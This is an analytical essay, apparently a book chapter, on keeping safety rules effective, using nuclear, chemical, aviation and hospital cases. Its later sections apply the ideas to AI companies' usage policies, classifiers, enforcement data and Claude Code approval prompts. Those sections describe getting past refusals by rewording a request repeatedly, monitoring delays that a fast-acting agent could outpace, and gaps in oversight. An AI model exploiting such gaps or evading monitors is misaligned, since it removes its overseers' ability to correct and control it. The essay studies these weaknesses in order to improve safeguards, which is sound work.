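A manager can rewrite a rule in an afternoon, but a new valve may have to wait several years for a plant shutdown. The Therac-25's manufacturer announced its hardware shutdown circuit about 20 months after the first known overdose, although much of that delay came from the company being slow to respond to users. A rule may therefore be the only protection against a new hazard for some time.

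Hardware is also hard to change, which protects it. A night-shift supervisor who wants to save 40 minutes can't widen a steel vessel, but can waive a sampling rule with a few words.

Programmable controls have less of this protection. On one platform that BSEE inspected, a project team had changed the control program to bypass groups of devices during construction work. Nobody reversed the changes, and the platform went back into production with its safety equipment still in place but the entire safety system bypassed. Changes to a software control may therefore need approval as strict as changes to a written rule.

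### Hazards that added hardware creates

When somebody at Buncefield pressed the fire alarm, it automatically started a pump to supply water for firefighting. A spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud of petrol vapour. The pump would have been useful in almost any other fire, but its designers may not have considered what would happen if it started inside such a cloud.

Safety equipment can also change how people work. Buncefield's supervisors had come to rely on alarms to tell them when a tank was nearly full, so when a gauge stuck, they lost the reading and had no alarm to prompt them to check it. The control screen showed a red emergency stop button for the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors didn't know that. In hospitals, nurses sometimes trusted the bar code scanner and stopped reading the label. Some peeled the bar codes off medicine packages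 to scan them all at once, so unlabelled tablets built up on the cart.

More hardware therefore isn't always safer, and a simpler device may be better than one with extra functions. The Buncefield lever had a lower position only so that customers could also use the switch to detect low fuel levels. Tank 912 didn't need that position, which could only disable the switch. After the explosion, the manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below horizontal, so the switch no longer depends on somebody putting back a padlock.

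## How a rule is kept in force

Plants usually inspect and test their important valves on a schedule, but a written rule may get little attention once it is approved. Some industries have tried to maintain rules the way they maintain equipment. The US nuclear weapons complex has one of the most detailed methods, which began with complaints about rules that nobody was maintaining.

### Recommendation 2002-3

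In December 2002 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board told the Energy Secretary that a rule that does the job of an important safety device should receive the same care as the device. Its Recommendation 2002-3, *Requirements for the Design, Implementation, and Maintenance of Administrative Controls* (2002), gives three examples of rules that had not received that care.

In one part of Savannah River, a rule limited combustible material near some process tanks to the equivalent of 400 pounds of wood. But the site's procedure for controlling combustibles didn't cover that area. The contractor found that there might be as much as 5,670 pounds, 14 times the limit and enough to fuel a fire that could boil off the tanks' contents. It replaced the limit on combustibles with a limit on the concentration of plutonium in the tanks, which was also an administrative control.

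At Y-12, 21 rules protected one wing of a building from fire. Staff hadn't always updated them when plans or equipment changed, compliance was poor, and nobody periodically checked that they still worked. The Board thought a fire suppression system could replace many of them. Los Alamos had planned to start a new plutonium process without first making many of the important rules formal safety requirements.

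The Board asked for requirements on how to design a reliable rule, what operating limits to set, how to train people, how to check periodically that the rule still works, and how to investigate when it fails. In response, the Department of Energy created a category called the "specific administrative control". This is a rule that prevents or limits a particular accident, where hardware doing the same job would count as important safety equipment. The department first published DOE-STD-1186, its standard for writing and maintaining such rules, in 2004. The current version is *Specific Administrative Controls* (2016).

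### Fifty grams of tritium

The standard includes a sample rule that limits a facility to less than 50 grams of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Whoever writes such a rule must first state its purpose. Here, the safety analysis assumes that a fire burns through the whole facility and oxidises all 50 grams, giving a member of the public a dose of up to 15 rem. The limit ensures that a real fire couldn't involve more tritium than the analysis assumed.

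The writers must also justify using a rule, because the department prefers hardware. It ranks even equipment that only reduces the harm from an accident above a rule that prevents one. A rule is acceptable here because no device can easily cap the amount of tritium in a set of buildings.

Analysts next consider whether people can carry out the rule. To stay within the tritium limit, staff have to log every transfer in or out and allow for losses and radioactive decay. Under the standard, analysts must consider how clear and difficult the task is, how well the instruments suit it, and whether workers have time to do it and recover from a mistake. They must also consider stress from sources such as noise, heat and protective clothing. For example, an analyst might ask whether a worker accepting a delivery at a shift change can find the current total and refuse the delivery if it would push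 the total over the limit.

The answers determine the training, which should include written and practical exams. Knowledgeable people who didn't write the rule should test it before it takes effect and periodically afterwards, through dry runs, exercises or walkthroughs of the procedure. In the tritium example, staff also measure the physical inventory and compare it with the log.

The tritium limit has no safety margin, because it equals the amount in the accident analysis. The standard's other example, a store for radioactive waste, has one. The analysis assumes 2,000 curies (a measure of radioactivity, here adjusted for how hazardous each material is), but the limit is 1,800. Each drum must contain less than 150 curies and each crate less than 300. If the store is at its limit and somebody forgets to log a drum, the true total stays below

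1,800 + 150 = 1,950 curies.

A forgotten crate could bring it to almost 2,100. The margin therefore covers one forgotten drum but not necessarily one forgotten crate.

Staff must verify every month that the total is within the limit. If it is too high, they have an hour to stop accepting waste and three weeks to correct the problem. The standard lets them do the monthly check by querying the waste database, which would show a recorded total above the limit but not a container that nobody had entered.

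### Twenty years of the standard

The Board closed its recommendation in October 2013, almost 11 years after issuing it, according to the timeline in the Department of Energy's *Recommendation 2002-3*. The department had told the Board that several reviews had verified that sites were implementing these controls properly (ExchangeMonitor, 2014).

A later review, the Department of Energy's *Independent Assessment of Specific Administrative Controls* (2024), was less reassuring. The department's independent oversight office visited eight locations between the 2020 and 2023 financial years and examined 91 specific administrative controls and 61 ordinary ones.

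| Problem | Controls affected |
|---|---|
| Description or evaluation didn't follow the required format | 43 of 91 specific controls |
| Evaluation or performance criteria were inadequate | 16 of 91 |
| Rule relied on equipment whose importance to safety nobody had evaluated | 21 of 91 |
| Working documents didn't properly include the required limits or actions | 6 of 91 |
| Safety analysis wrongly counted an ordinary rule as reducing risk | 29 of 61 ordinary controls |

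The first figure overstates the problem, because the missing information was often elsewhere in the safety analysis. The last figure is more serious. In the most extreme case, an analysis relied on a general safety programme to reduce the harm from an earthquake. Without that assumed reduction, the calculated dose to workers exceeded the threshold by thousands of rem.

Workers knew how to carry out every specific control that the assessors examined. This is encouraging, but inspectors can't tell from such demonstrations how people work on an ordinary night shift. The office also chose the eight locations after desk reviews of 16, so they weren't a random sample. Without a comparison from before 2004, we can't tell from the assessment whether the standard made rules more reliable.

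The checking had partly become a review of paperwork. Contractors at seven of the eight locations periodically checked whether working documents included the requirements from the safety analysis. Contractors at only three also verified that the rules worked, by watching the work or running exercises. Savannah River's federal office did better, examining a sample of these rules every three years in much the same way as it examined safety equipment. Pantex, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons, gave particular rules an "owner", like the engineer responsible for a safety system.

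This work takes money and staff time. Most of the contractors intended to adopt the department's newer format for safety analyses, which has clearer criteria, but these efforts had commonly been delayed for years. Pantex made considerable progress only after it set aside people and funding.

The standard was never compulsory across the department. After the Board pressed for binding requirements in 2020, the department began writing a new order. Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2024) objected that a draft required the special treatment only when a rule was the sole protection credited against an accident. Under that wording, a site could have one strong control that gave little protection and rely for the rest on something as broad as its emergency response programme. In February 2026, Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *DOE Standards of Interest to the DNFSB* (2026) still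 listed the order's date as "TBD". That August the department replaced a related order with Department of Energy's *Facility Safety* (2026), which requires designers of new facilities to identify specific administrative controls but refers them to DOE-STD-1186 only "as per site contract".

### Watching ordinary flights

Airlines have a more direct way to find out how people work. In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), trained observers ride in the cockpit on ordinary flights. The psychologist Robert Helmreich and his colleagues at the University of Texas developed the method with airlines in the 1990s. Crews can refuse to be observed, the observers don't record names, and the airline agrees not to punish anyone for what the observers see.

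Observers count threats, such as bad weather or a confusing instruction from air traffic control, and errors by the crew. They also note whether the crew caught each error or let it lead to another error or an "undesired state", such as flying too fast or at the wrong height.

In Helmreich's early audits, more than half of the errors were deliberate departures from procedure, and only about 2 per cent of these led to another error or an undesired state. Errors caused by a lack of skill or knowledge made up about 5 per cent of the total, but roughly two-thirds of them led to one of these outcomes. In a larger collection of later audits, about four flights in five had at least one error.

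A skipped checklist matters only on the occasional flight when something it covers is wrong, so the 2 per cent figure doesn't mean that ignoring procedures is safe.

Continental Airlines audited itself in 1996, changed its training, and reported about 70 per cent fewer unstable approaches in its next audit, in 2000. Other changes over those four years may have contributed, and there was no comparison airline.

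The audit mainly takes staff time, because an airline has to train observers and put them on many flights. Crews may fly more carefully with an observer behind them, although the number of deliberate departures from procedure suggests that they don't hide everything. The audit becomes a formality if the airline keeps collecting figures without changing its procedures or training. It also stops being useful if a manager punishes one crew and others start refusing observers.

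### Reporting without blame

Observers see only a small sample of the work, so organisations also ask people to report their own departures from the rules. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976. If a pilot promptly reports an unintentional violation, the aviation regulator will generally not impose a penalty, though this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

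Protection from punishment can greatly increase reporting. In 2001, Denmark changed its law to give people in aviation confidentiality and protection from penalties when they reported mistakes. Its air traffic control service received about 15 reports in the year before the new system began and more than 900 in the system's first year. Most of the increase must reflect a greater willingness to report, because controllers can't have made sixty times as many mistakes. These figures don't show whether flying became safer.

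Staff will stop sending reports unless somebody reads them, looks for patterns and tells staff what changed. Running a reporting system also means the organisation gives up some of its power to punish. The system can become a formality if managers treat the number of reports as a target, since staff can meet it with trivial ones. If managers treat a low number as a sign of safety, staff have a reason not to report.

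Reports are also hard to compare unless everyone agrees on what counts as a violation. In a 2024 letter, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board said that weapons sites interpreted the term differently when applying their safety requirements. It wanted the Department of Energy to include cases where staff perform a required check so badly that it doesn't establish whether the equipment works. Otherwise, these cases would appear as successes in a record of completed checks.

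How investigators handle a report also matters. The Department of Energy standard warns that "human error" is a poor explanation for a broken rule because it gives little idea of how to prevent a recurrence. The standard recommends investigators who understand both human performance and the process involved.

### Rewriting rules with the people who use them

If reports or observations show that people keep breaking a rule, the rule may be the problem. In its 2001 report on criticality safety, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board urged criticality engineers to spend more time on the process floor, because they needed workers' advice to write controls that would work. It also praised sites that marked criticality steps in their procedures so workers could tell which steps prevented a chain reaction. At Pantex, engineers, operations staff and nuclear safety specialists together assess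 whether people can reliably follow the most important rules.

Support for having workers help rewrite safety rules comes mostly from the judgement of experienced people. A good test would compare how often workers broke a rule before and after they helped rewrite it, preferably alongside some unchanged rules. Even that could mislead, because workers may break the new rule less often simply because it demands less.

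The method takes workers and engineers away from other tasks, but it can be cheaper than repeatedly retraining people to follow a bad procedure. The group writing the rule also has to include people elsewhere who rely on it. A radio procedure written only by the helicopter crews over Iraq could have worked well for their own flights and still left the fighter pilots unable to hear them. Consultation is least useful when managers ask for comments on a finished draft and workers know nothing will change.

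### Removing rules

Removing an unnecessary rule leaves people more time for the others. But a rule can look unnecessary because the accident it prevents is rare, or because nobody remembers its purpose. Before removing a rule, a plant needs to find out which accident it was meant to prevent and what else now prevents that accident. Savannah River did something like this when it replaced its limit on combustibles with another limit, after working out what a fire could do.

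The Department of Energy recently removed rules on a much larger scale. It cut more than 750 pages from its orders, about two-thirds of the total, to speed up a programme of experimental reactors, according to NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026). The new orders reduced record-keeping, eliminated at least one key safety role and raised the radiation dose that triggers an official accident investigation. The department said that cutting unnecessary regulation would help innovation "without jeopardizing safety". Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, said the department was wrecking the system that had prevented another accident like Three Mile Island.

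The department shared the new orders with the companies in the programme but didn't tell the public about them. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) reports that the orders appeared on a laboratory website after a freedom of information request.

The page count is poor evidence for either side. A shorter order may be easier to follow, and many of the deleted pages concerned guards and security rather than reactor accidents. The higher threshold for investigations is more worrying because it would reduce the number of investigations even if workers' exposure stayed the same, which could make the safety record appear to improve.

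In August 2026 the Department of Energy also announced changes to the rules for its laboratories and weapons plants, which it described as modernisation (*Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations*, 2026). According to a letter to the department's inspector general, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), the department revised 46 directives and cancelled four. The writers fear that this will eliminate standardised reporting of incidents and injuries, and ask what safety analysis justified the changes. Without comparable reports from before and after, the effect would be very hard to measure.

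### Replacing a rule with hardware

A plant can sometimes avoid maintaining a rule by installing equipment that makes the rule unnecessary, such as the fire suppression system at Y-12. This method has the best experimental support because trials have found fewer injuries with engineering controls, although they didn't compare the controls directly with rules.

Where full replacement is impractical, equipment can make two checks less alike. The Department of Energy standard gives the example of transferring liquid from a narrow tank to one with an unsafe shape. Workers could send two samples to the laboratory, but the same laboratory mistake might spoil both results. If they instead send one sample and use a radiation monitor to measure the liquid as it passes through the transfer line, a single mistake is less likely to defeat both checks.

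The plant then has to buy the monitor and pay for its proof tests. It also has to recognise that a rule may depend on existing equipment. An instruction to close a valve when an alarm sounds is useless if the alarm is broken. Nearly a quarter of the rules in the 2024 assessment relied on equipment whose importance to safety nobody had evaluated.

The department lets existing facilities weigh the cost of new hardware against its benefits, and asks them to explain why they chose a rule instead. That explanation can also become a formality. A device that was too expensive in 2005 may be cheap now, but the plant's staff will notice only if somebody reviews the decision.

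### Signs of decay that a supervisor can count

A supervisor can find out whether a rule is weakening without waiting for an audit. Some of the warning signs in earlier accidents and inspections were easy to count, though each could also have a harmless explanation.

| What to count | What it may mean | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "Temporary" exceptions that have passed their end date | The exception has become the normal practice | A spare part is late and another control is in place |
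| Floor copies that differ from the current procedure | Workers are following an old rule, as at Idaho | Only the wording changed |
| Check results recorded after the step they should precede | The check no longer prevents anything | Someone entered the result late |
| Missing sign-offs | Workers are skipping the check, or, if there are never any gaps, filling in the form afterwards | The software won't continue without a sign-off |
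| Departures found by visitors but not reported by the crew | People are afraid to report, or no longer notice | The crew didn't know it had to report them |
| Workers who can't explain what a rule prevents | They may not recognise when a change makes it unsafe | They are new and still in training |

A perfect record is the easiest of these signs to mistake for success. Suppose that a plant's safety analysis assumes workers forget to sample 1 batch in 100, and they process 100 batches a year. The chance of five years without a single gap in the records is

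0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007,

or less than 1 per cent. Either the workers are much better than the analysis assumes, or somebody is filling in the gaps. If they really forget only 1 batch in 1,000, the chance of a perfect record is 61 per cent, so the same record is no cause for suspicion. The times of the samples and transfers may settle which it is.

Outdated floor copies are easier to check for. If 10 per cent of the copies at a large plant are out of date, a supervisor who picks 30 at random has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one outdated copy. The check takes perhaps an afternoon and works best if the supervisor arrives unannounced and collects the copies from the benches where people use them.

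## Which limits on AI systems depend on people

Companies that offer AI models to the public also limit how people use them, partly through written rules and partly through software. Two of the largest, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced new usage policies in October 2026. A usage policy states what people may use a company's models for. It is an administrative control because nothing in the text stops anyone from breaking it. The companies' other limits are harder to classify.

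### Five kinds of limit

Suppose that a customer wants to use a model to send fraudulent emails. Five kinds of limit might get in his way.

| Limit | How it could hinder the fraud | Nearest industrial equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms and usage policy | The customer decides to comply | Written rule |
| Review of flagged accounts | Staff, helped by software, notice the emails and close the account | Inspection |
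| Instructions to the model | The model follows an instruction to discuss only banking | Written rule, but software has to follow it |
| Trained refusals and classifiers | The model declines, or a separate program blocks the answer | Active engineered control that is right only some of the time |
| Withheld access | The model has no connection to an email system | Passive engineered control, as long as nobody changes the settings |

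Anthropic's contract with its users depends entirely on people. The *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the usage policy part of the agreement each user accepts, but a user can accept it and still write emails the policy prohibits.

Instructions to an AI model are hard to class as either administrative or engineered controls. They usually come from the operator, the organisation that deploys the model in its own product, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot. The operator writes them in ordinary language, like rules for staff. A model won't skip an instruction out of tiredness or because colleagues do, as staff might, but it may misread the instruction, or a persistent user may persuade it to ignore it.

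Trained refusals and classifiers most resemble an interlock, because they have to detect a problem and respond to it. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes how the company trains its models to recognise harmful requests, even disguised ones, and runs several classifiers during a conversation, each built to detect a particular kind of violation.

However, an interlock on a uranium tank doesn't face anyone who is trying to get past it. Suppose that a refusal fails 1 time in 1,000, and someone rewords the same request 1,000 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

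1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Adding a classifier helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the model. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models that the company has instructed or retrained for the task, so they may miss some of the same requests as the model. Only testing the model and the classifier together would show how often this happens.

Withholding access is the limit on AI systems most like an engineered control such as a narrow vessel. A model with no connection to a payment system can't move money, however someone words the request. But a permission is a software setting, so an administrator can remove this protection in seconds. People also decide who gets access. Anthropic, for example, lets some cybersecurity and life sciences users apply for looser safeguards.

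The categories can overlap, as in one of Anthropic's new rules, a contract term that software mostly enforces. The rule forbids "sustained and needless" cruelty towards the company's models. Some Claude models can end a conversation with an abusive user, and Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* quotes Anthropic as calling this the "primary enforcement mechanism". The Insider's *Anthropic запретила грубое общение с ИИ Claude* reports that the company didn't say whether it would also ban people for breaking the rule.

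### A written rule that requires hardware

Anthropic announced its new *Usage Policy* on 8 October, with effect from 12 November, according to the law firm Marks & Clerk's article *Be Nice To Claude* (2026). Safety engineers will recognise the policy's special requirements for customers who let a model control hazardous equipment without a person approving its commands. The equipment includes vehicles, presses, radiation sources, medical devices and industrial plant.

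A qualified person must be able to observe the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or stay in a safe state if that person intervenes or it loses its connection to Anthropic. Limits on speed, force, temperature, pressure or dose must be enforced "by the equipment or a controller independent of model output".

The requirement for a separate controller is a good one, because the controller can block the command if a model directs a robot arm to move too fast. Hardware interlocks on the Therac-20, a radiation therapy machine, similarly limited the harm from its software error. The requirement for a qualified person is weaker, because someone who is able to watch a machine may not be watching it.

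Anthropic is also developing a Model Hardware Standard, a common format for telling a model how a machine works. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*, the maker of a robot arm can use it to specify the speeds and angles allowed to the model. Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* says the company is still building safety evaluations with its partners. Marks & Clerk report that customers must comply with the standard, but the usage policy doesn't mention it. Whether they must comply matters because a speed limit in a file that the model reads is only an instruction unless something else enforces it.

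The policy does not describe any inspection of customers' equipment. Anthropic may be able to see the commands its model sends to a press, but not whether the emergency stop works or the qualified person is present. The rule requires an engineered control, but the customer's staff have to install and maintain it.

### From the rule to the closed account

A single prohibited use illustrates the steps in enforcing a policy. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force from 20 November, explicitly forbid people to extract its models' "protected reasoning", the step-by-step working that a model produces but doesn't show to users. A rival could use this reasoning to train its own model, and OpenAI argues that such training can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. The ban also covers people who extract the reasoning for someone else.

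OpenAI had already dealt with a large case that summer. Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) relays the account OpenAI published on 30 September. The activity began at low volume on 1 July and grew to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 accounts on 24 and 25 July. Investigators later found a related group of more than 15,000 users. OpenAI said it had stopped all of the group's activity by 28 July.

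That averages no more than four requests per account during the surge. A reviewer checking accounts one at a time could easily have missed the pattern, which was much clearer across all of them.

According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the company usually detects violations through classifiers, lists of blocked terms and other automated tools, or through reports from people. Staff "may review flagged content", which leaves open how often a person looks before OpenAI acts. The company can then issue a warning, restrict the account or close it. OpenAI says in its help pages that it gives users a chance to correct some violations before deactivating their accounts.

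In the July case, OpenAI suspended or restricted accounts, tightened its registration checks, increased its monitoring of linked networks and closed a technical loophole. The last step is probably the most durable, because it doesn't require anyone to recognise the next set of accounts.

A user who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal by email or through its support service, and the company says it may reconsider and reverse its decision. In the forum thread *Account Deactivated*, support acknowledged that a known fault in OpenAI's systems had wrongly deactivated some accounts, while users complained that OpenAI was rejecting their appeals without explanation. The thread doesn't show how many people the fault affected.

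Anthropic similarly provides an appeal form for banned users. *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says replies are taking longer than normal because of a recent launch and more email. For customers who connect their own software to Claude, the company bases warnings on violations across the whole account. One abusive user of a shop's chatbot could therefore contribute to a warning for the shop. Marks & Clerk advise businesses to check whether their terms of use cover such behaviour.

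Anthropic and OpenAI can apply different rules to different customers. Anthropic's policy lets it adapt its restrictions by contract to the mission and legal powers of certain government customers, if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. OpenAI can also grant exceptions case by case, and it requires prior approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses. These exceptions may be sensible, but a reader of the public policies can't tell exactly which limits apply to a given agency.

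### What the enforcement figures leave out

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |
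| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 |

The increase could mean that more people broke the rules, that Anthropic got better at catching them, or that it had more users. A few people may have opened large numbers of accounts. The company gives no breakdown by reason.

The periods may not be comparable. Anthropic's reports for late 2024 (Anthropic (2025)) and early 2025 (Anthropic (2025)) described bans as a response to violations of its usage policy. Its report for late 2025 and its latest report also mention breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported countries. Some of the 11.4 million accounts may therefore have belonged to people who did nothing harmful with the model but lived in an unsupported country.

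Appeals give some idea of how many bans were mistaken. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, or about 11 per cent of the number of appeals, up from 3 per cent in the previous six months. The number of mistaken bans would be 42,000 if every wrongly banned user appealed successfully, and about 1.2 million if users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did. The true number is probably well below 1.2 million, since someone who opens accounts in bulk for fraud has little reason to appeal, but some innocent users will have given up.

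The most important missing figure is the number of violations that nobody caught. Suppose for simplicity that all the bans were correct. Anthropic's published total of 11.4 million could then mean that it caught 95 per cent of 12 million accounts that broke the rules, or 11 per cent of 100 million.

A company could estimate what it misses by having reviewers read a random sample of conversations that its software didn't flag. If they read 10,000 and found no violations, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the rate of missed violations at 3 in 10,000. On a service with 100 million conversations, that could mean up to 30,000 missed violations. Reading more would narrow the range but intrude further on users' privacy. Testers could also plant violations, as researchers have done with medication errors, but this would only measure how well the company detects the kinds of misuse the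 testers thought of.

Outsiders sometimes find cases that a safeguard missed. ChatGPT can alert parents when a teenager has a worrying conversation. According to Income Magazine's *OpenAI restricţionează informaţiile despre arme oferite adolescenţilor prin ChatGPT*, the non-profit Common Sense Media found that alerts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders often came late or not at all. This finding is better evidence of how well the safeguard works than a count of the alerts OpenAI sent would be.

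Both companies publish the number of reports they make to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026, and Anthropic made 15,079 in the same period. The gap depends partly on the number of users, what they can upload and how well each company looks, so it doesn't show which service had the worse problem. More than four-fifths of Anthropic's reports came from matching images against databases of known abuse material, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new material. New material may be rarer or harder to detect.

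OpenAI also publishes moderation data under European law, but the data cover only users in the EU, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. The figures also count some warnings as suspensions and count several actions against one piece of content separately.

The companies also describe individual cases. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) summarises an OpenAI report on bans of romance scammers, influence operations and accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement. The Insider mentions four accounts belonging to Russian state media staff and contractors that Anthropic blocked. These reports help explain how misuse works, but they contain the cases where detection eventually succeeded, so their bias is the opposite of that in a collection of criticality accidents.

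### What the developer can see

When people use a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can record every request and response, with the time of each. A uranium plant has no comparable record of whether a worker looked at a dial before opening a valve. An auditor can also check how a model is used without visiting the users, so they can't improve their behaviour just for an inspection. If the developer keeps the logs, it can later search them with a better classifier and find violations it missed at the time.

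OpenAI has changed its controls to rely on this visibility. According to the change history in its usage policies, developers had to wait for OpenAI to approve their applications until October 2022. In November, it stopped requiring registration at all and turned to monitoring. This removed a check before use, so detection afterwards became more important.

Monitoring works less well when people use a model through another company. Anthropic says it works with the companies that offer Claude models on their platforms to monitor violations. Other businesses, known as model routers or gateways, pass requests from many customers to several models. From November 2026, OpenAI requires these intermediaries to get its approval first. It has brought back advance approval for cases where it may have trouble seeing who is using its models.

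Government use can be even harder to observe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote during the company's dispute with the Pentagon that it was the first leading AI developer to deploy models on the US government's classified networks (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, 2026). Anthropic's ordinary reviewers presumably can't read conversations on those networks as they would a consumer's. A developer that releases a model for download normally gets no logs from the copies people run.

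Even complete logs don't fully show how people use an answer. A request for a list of a town's elderly residents could come from a charity or a fraudster, and the conversation may look the same. The company also has to decide how to respond to what it sees, and having logs doesn't ensure that it will warn anyone. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting police to alarming chat logs connected with the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada.

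### Applying system-safety methods to an AI company

Some researchers have begun to analyse AI companies with the methods that engineers use on hazardous plants. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a hypothetical developer whose own staff write code with an AI agent, a model that carries out a series of actions with software tools. They considered the danger that people could no longer check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

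They assembled a description of the company's controls from published safety policies, laws and other public documents, then asked who was responsible for each control, what information that person would get, and what would happen if the response came too late. They decided against multiplying probabilities, as the NRC's scoring method does, because nobody has an accepted way to break this danger into measurable steps and there are no past catastrophes from which to estimate a rate.

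The documents described the technical controls in some detail, including access restrictions, monitoring and code review, but gave much less detail about the people in charge. They named no owner for four tasks: maintaining the access policy, assessing catastrophic risks, reporting incidents, and deciding to pause or restrict the system. They named someone who could expand the agent's use but nobody with matching authority to reduce it.

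Carlucci and colleagues also questioned a 30-minute monitoring delay. An agent making one change every ten seconds could make 180 changes before a warning arrived. Reviewers who approve each change separately may also miss the changes' combined effect. This resembles the build-up in the Columbia scrubber, where staff recorded individual deposits but nobody tracked the total.

The study can't establish that any real company has these weaknesses. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that an AI company may have someone in charge of pausing its systems without naming that person publicly. They also accept that other analysts might draw the system differently and find other hazards. Public documents can also make a company look safer than it is, just as Idaho's drawings showed an alarm that nobody had installed. The researchers therefore want companies to disclose more and to check whether their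 controls stay effective over time.

### The argument over nuclear comparisons

Most comparisons between AI and nuclear technology concern weapons and treaties rather than the handling of uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and sorts them into four areas: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Only the last is closely related to how a plant or company keeps its own limits working.

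Critics argue that nuclear weapons and AI are too different to compare. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. AI is also digital, harder to detect, changing quickly and largely controlled by private companies, and experts disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that even a loose comparison can be useful. It can supply concepts and widen the range of policies people are willing to consider, and finding out why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI is also informative.

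Her reply is reasonable for historians looking for ideas, but it sets a low bar, since even a failed comparison would count as useful. Someone who wants to copy a particular control needs more than that. A criticality specialist can calculate *k* for a tank and say how much uranium is too much, but there is no similar calculation for how many fraudulent emails a model will help to write. The comparison is more convincing when applied to the people who enforce the limits. A reviewer who sees thousands of harmless alerts may start closing them unread, just as a plant worker may stop waiting for sample results that are always fine.

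## Human approval and checking of AI systems' actions

A person's approval of a single action is the check on AI that most resembles a plant sign-off. A coding agent is a model that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default stopped to ask for the user's approval before it changed a file or ran a command. By the NRC's definition, this is an enhanced administrative control because equipment prompts the person to act. Unlike a worker who has to remember to take a sample, the user can't forget the check, but he can approve a command without reading it.

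### How often users approve

Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of approval requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent and suggested that many people were approving requests by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't establish that reviewers are careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97 commands in 100 if 97 were harmless and useful. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to disagree with it. But people can dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety, so the rejection rate for plans isn't really comparable with the approval rate for commands.

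Many users bypassed some or all of the approval requests. Anthropic could count these bypasses because, unlike careless approvals, they leave a record. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

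### A planted command

To find out how carefully people read approval requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving the request did no harm.

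The testers rejected the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time. They rejected it about 17 per cent of the time early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of the time after 50 or more requests. The NRC's highest failure rate for a worker responding to a rare event is 1 in 10, while these testers failed more than 8 times in 10.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, because the code wasn't theirs and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been quicker to click from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Approving a command is also only one specific way of accepting AI advice, so the result may not apply to others, such as a doctor reading an AI's diagnosis. Still, ordinary users would have to be several times more attentive than the testers for their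 approval to be a reliable safeguard.

### A classifier in the user's place

Anthropic replaced most of the approval requests with a classifier that blocks risky actions before they happen. This "auto mode" became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and on 22 October the company said that most Claude apps would follow. The change replaced an administrative control with an active engineered one, as the hierarchy of controls recommends.

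The classifier did much better than the testers on the same 1,053 commands. Anthropic's published totals give the following breakdown.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it allowed. The testers and the classifier therefore tended to miss the same commands. Using both would have reduced the misses from 116 to 110, a very small benefit for interrupting the user at every step.

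Anthropic tried to make the classifier independent of the agent. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to present a dangerous action as safe. On the Sydney hospital wards, by contrast, the first nurse usually told the second what to expect.

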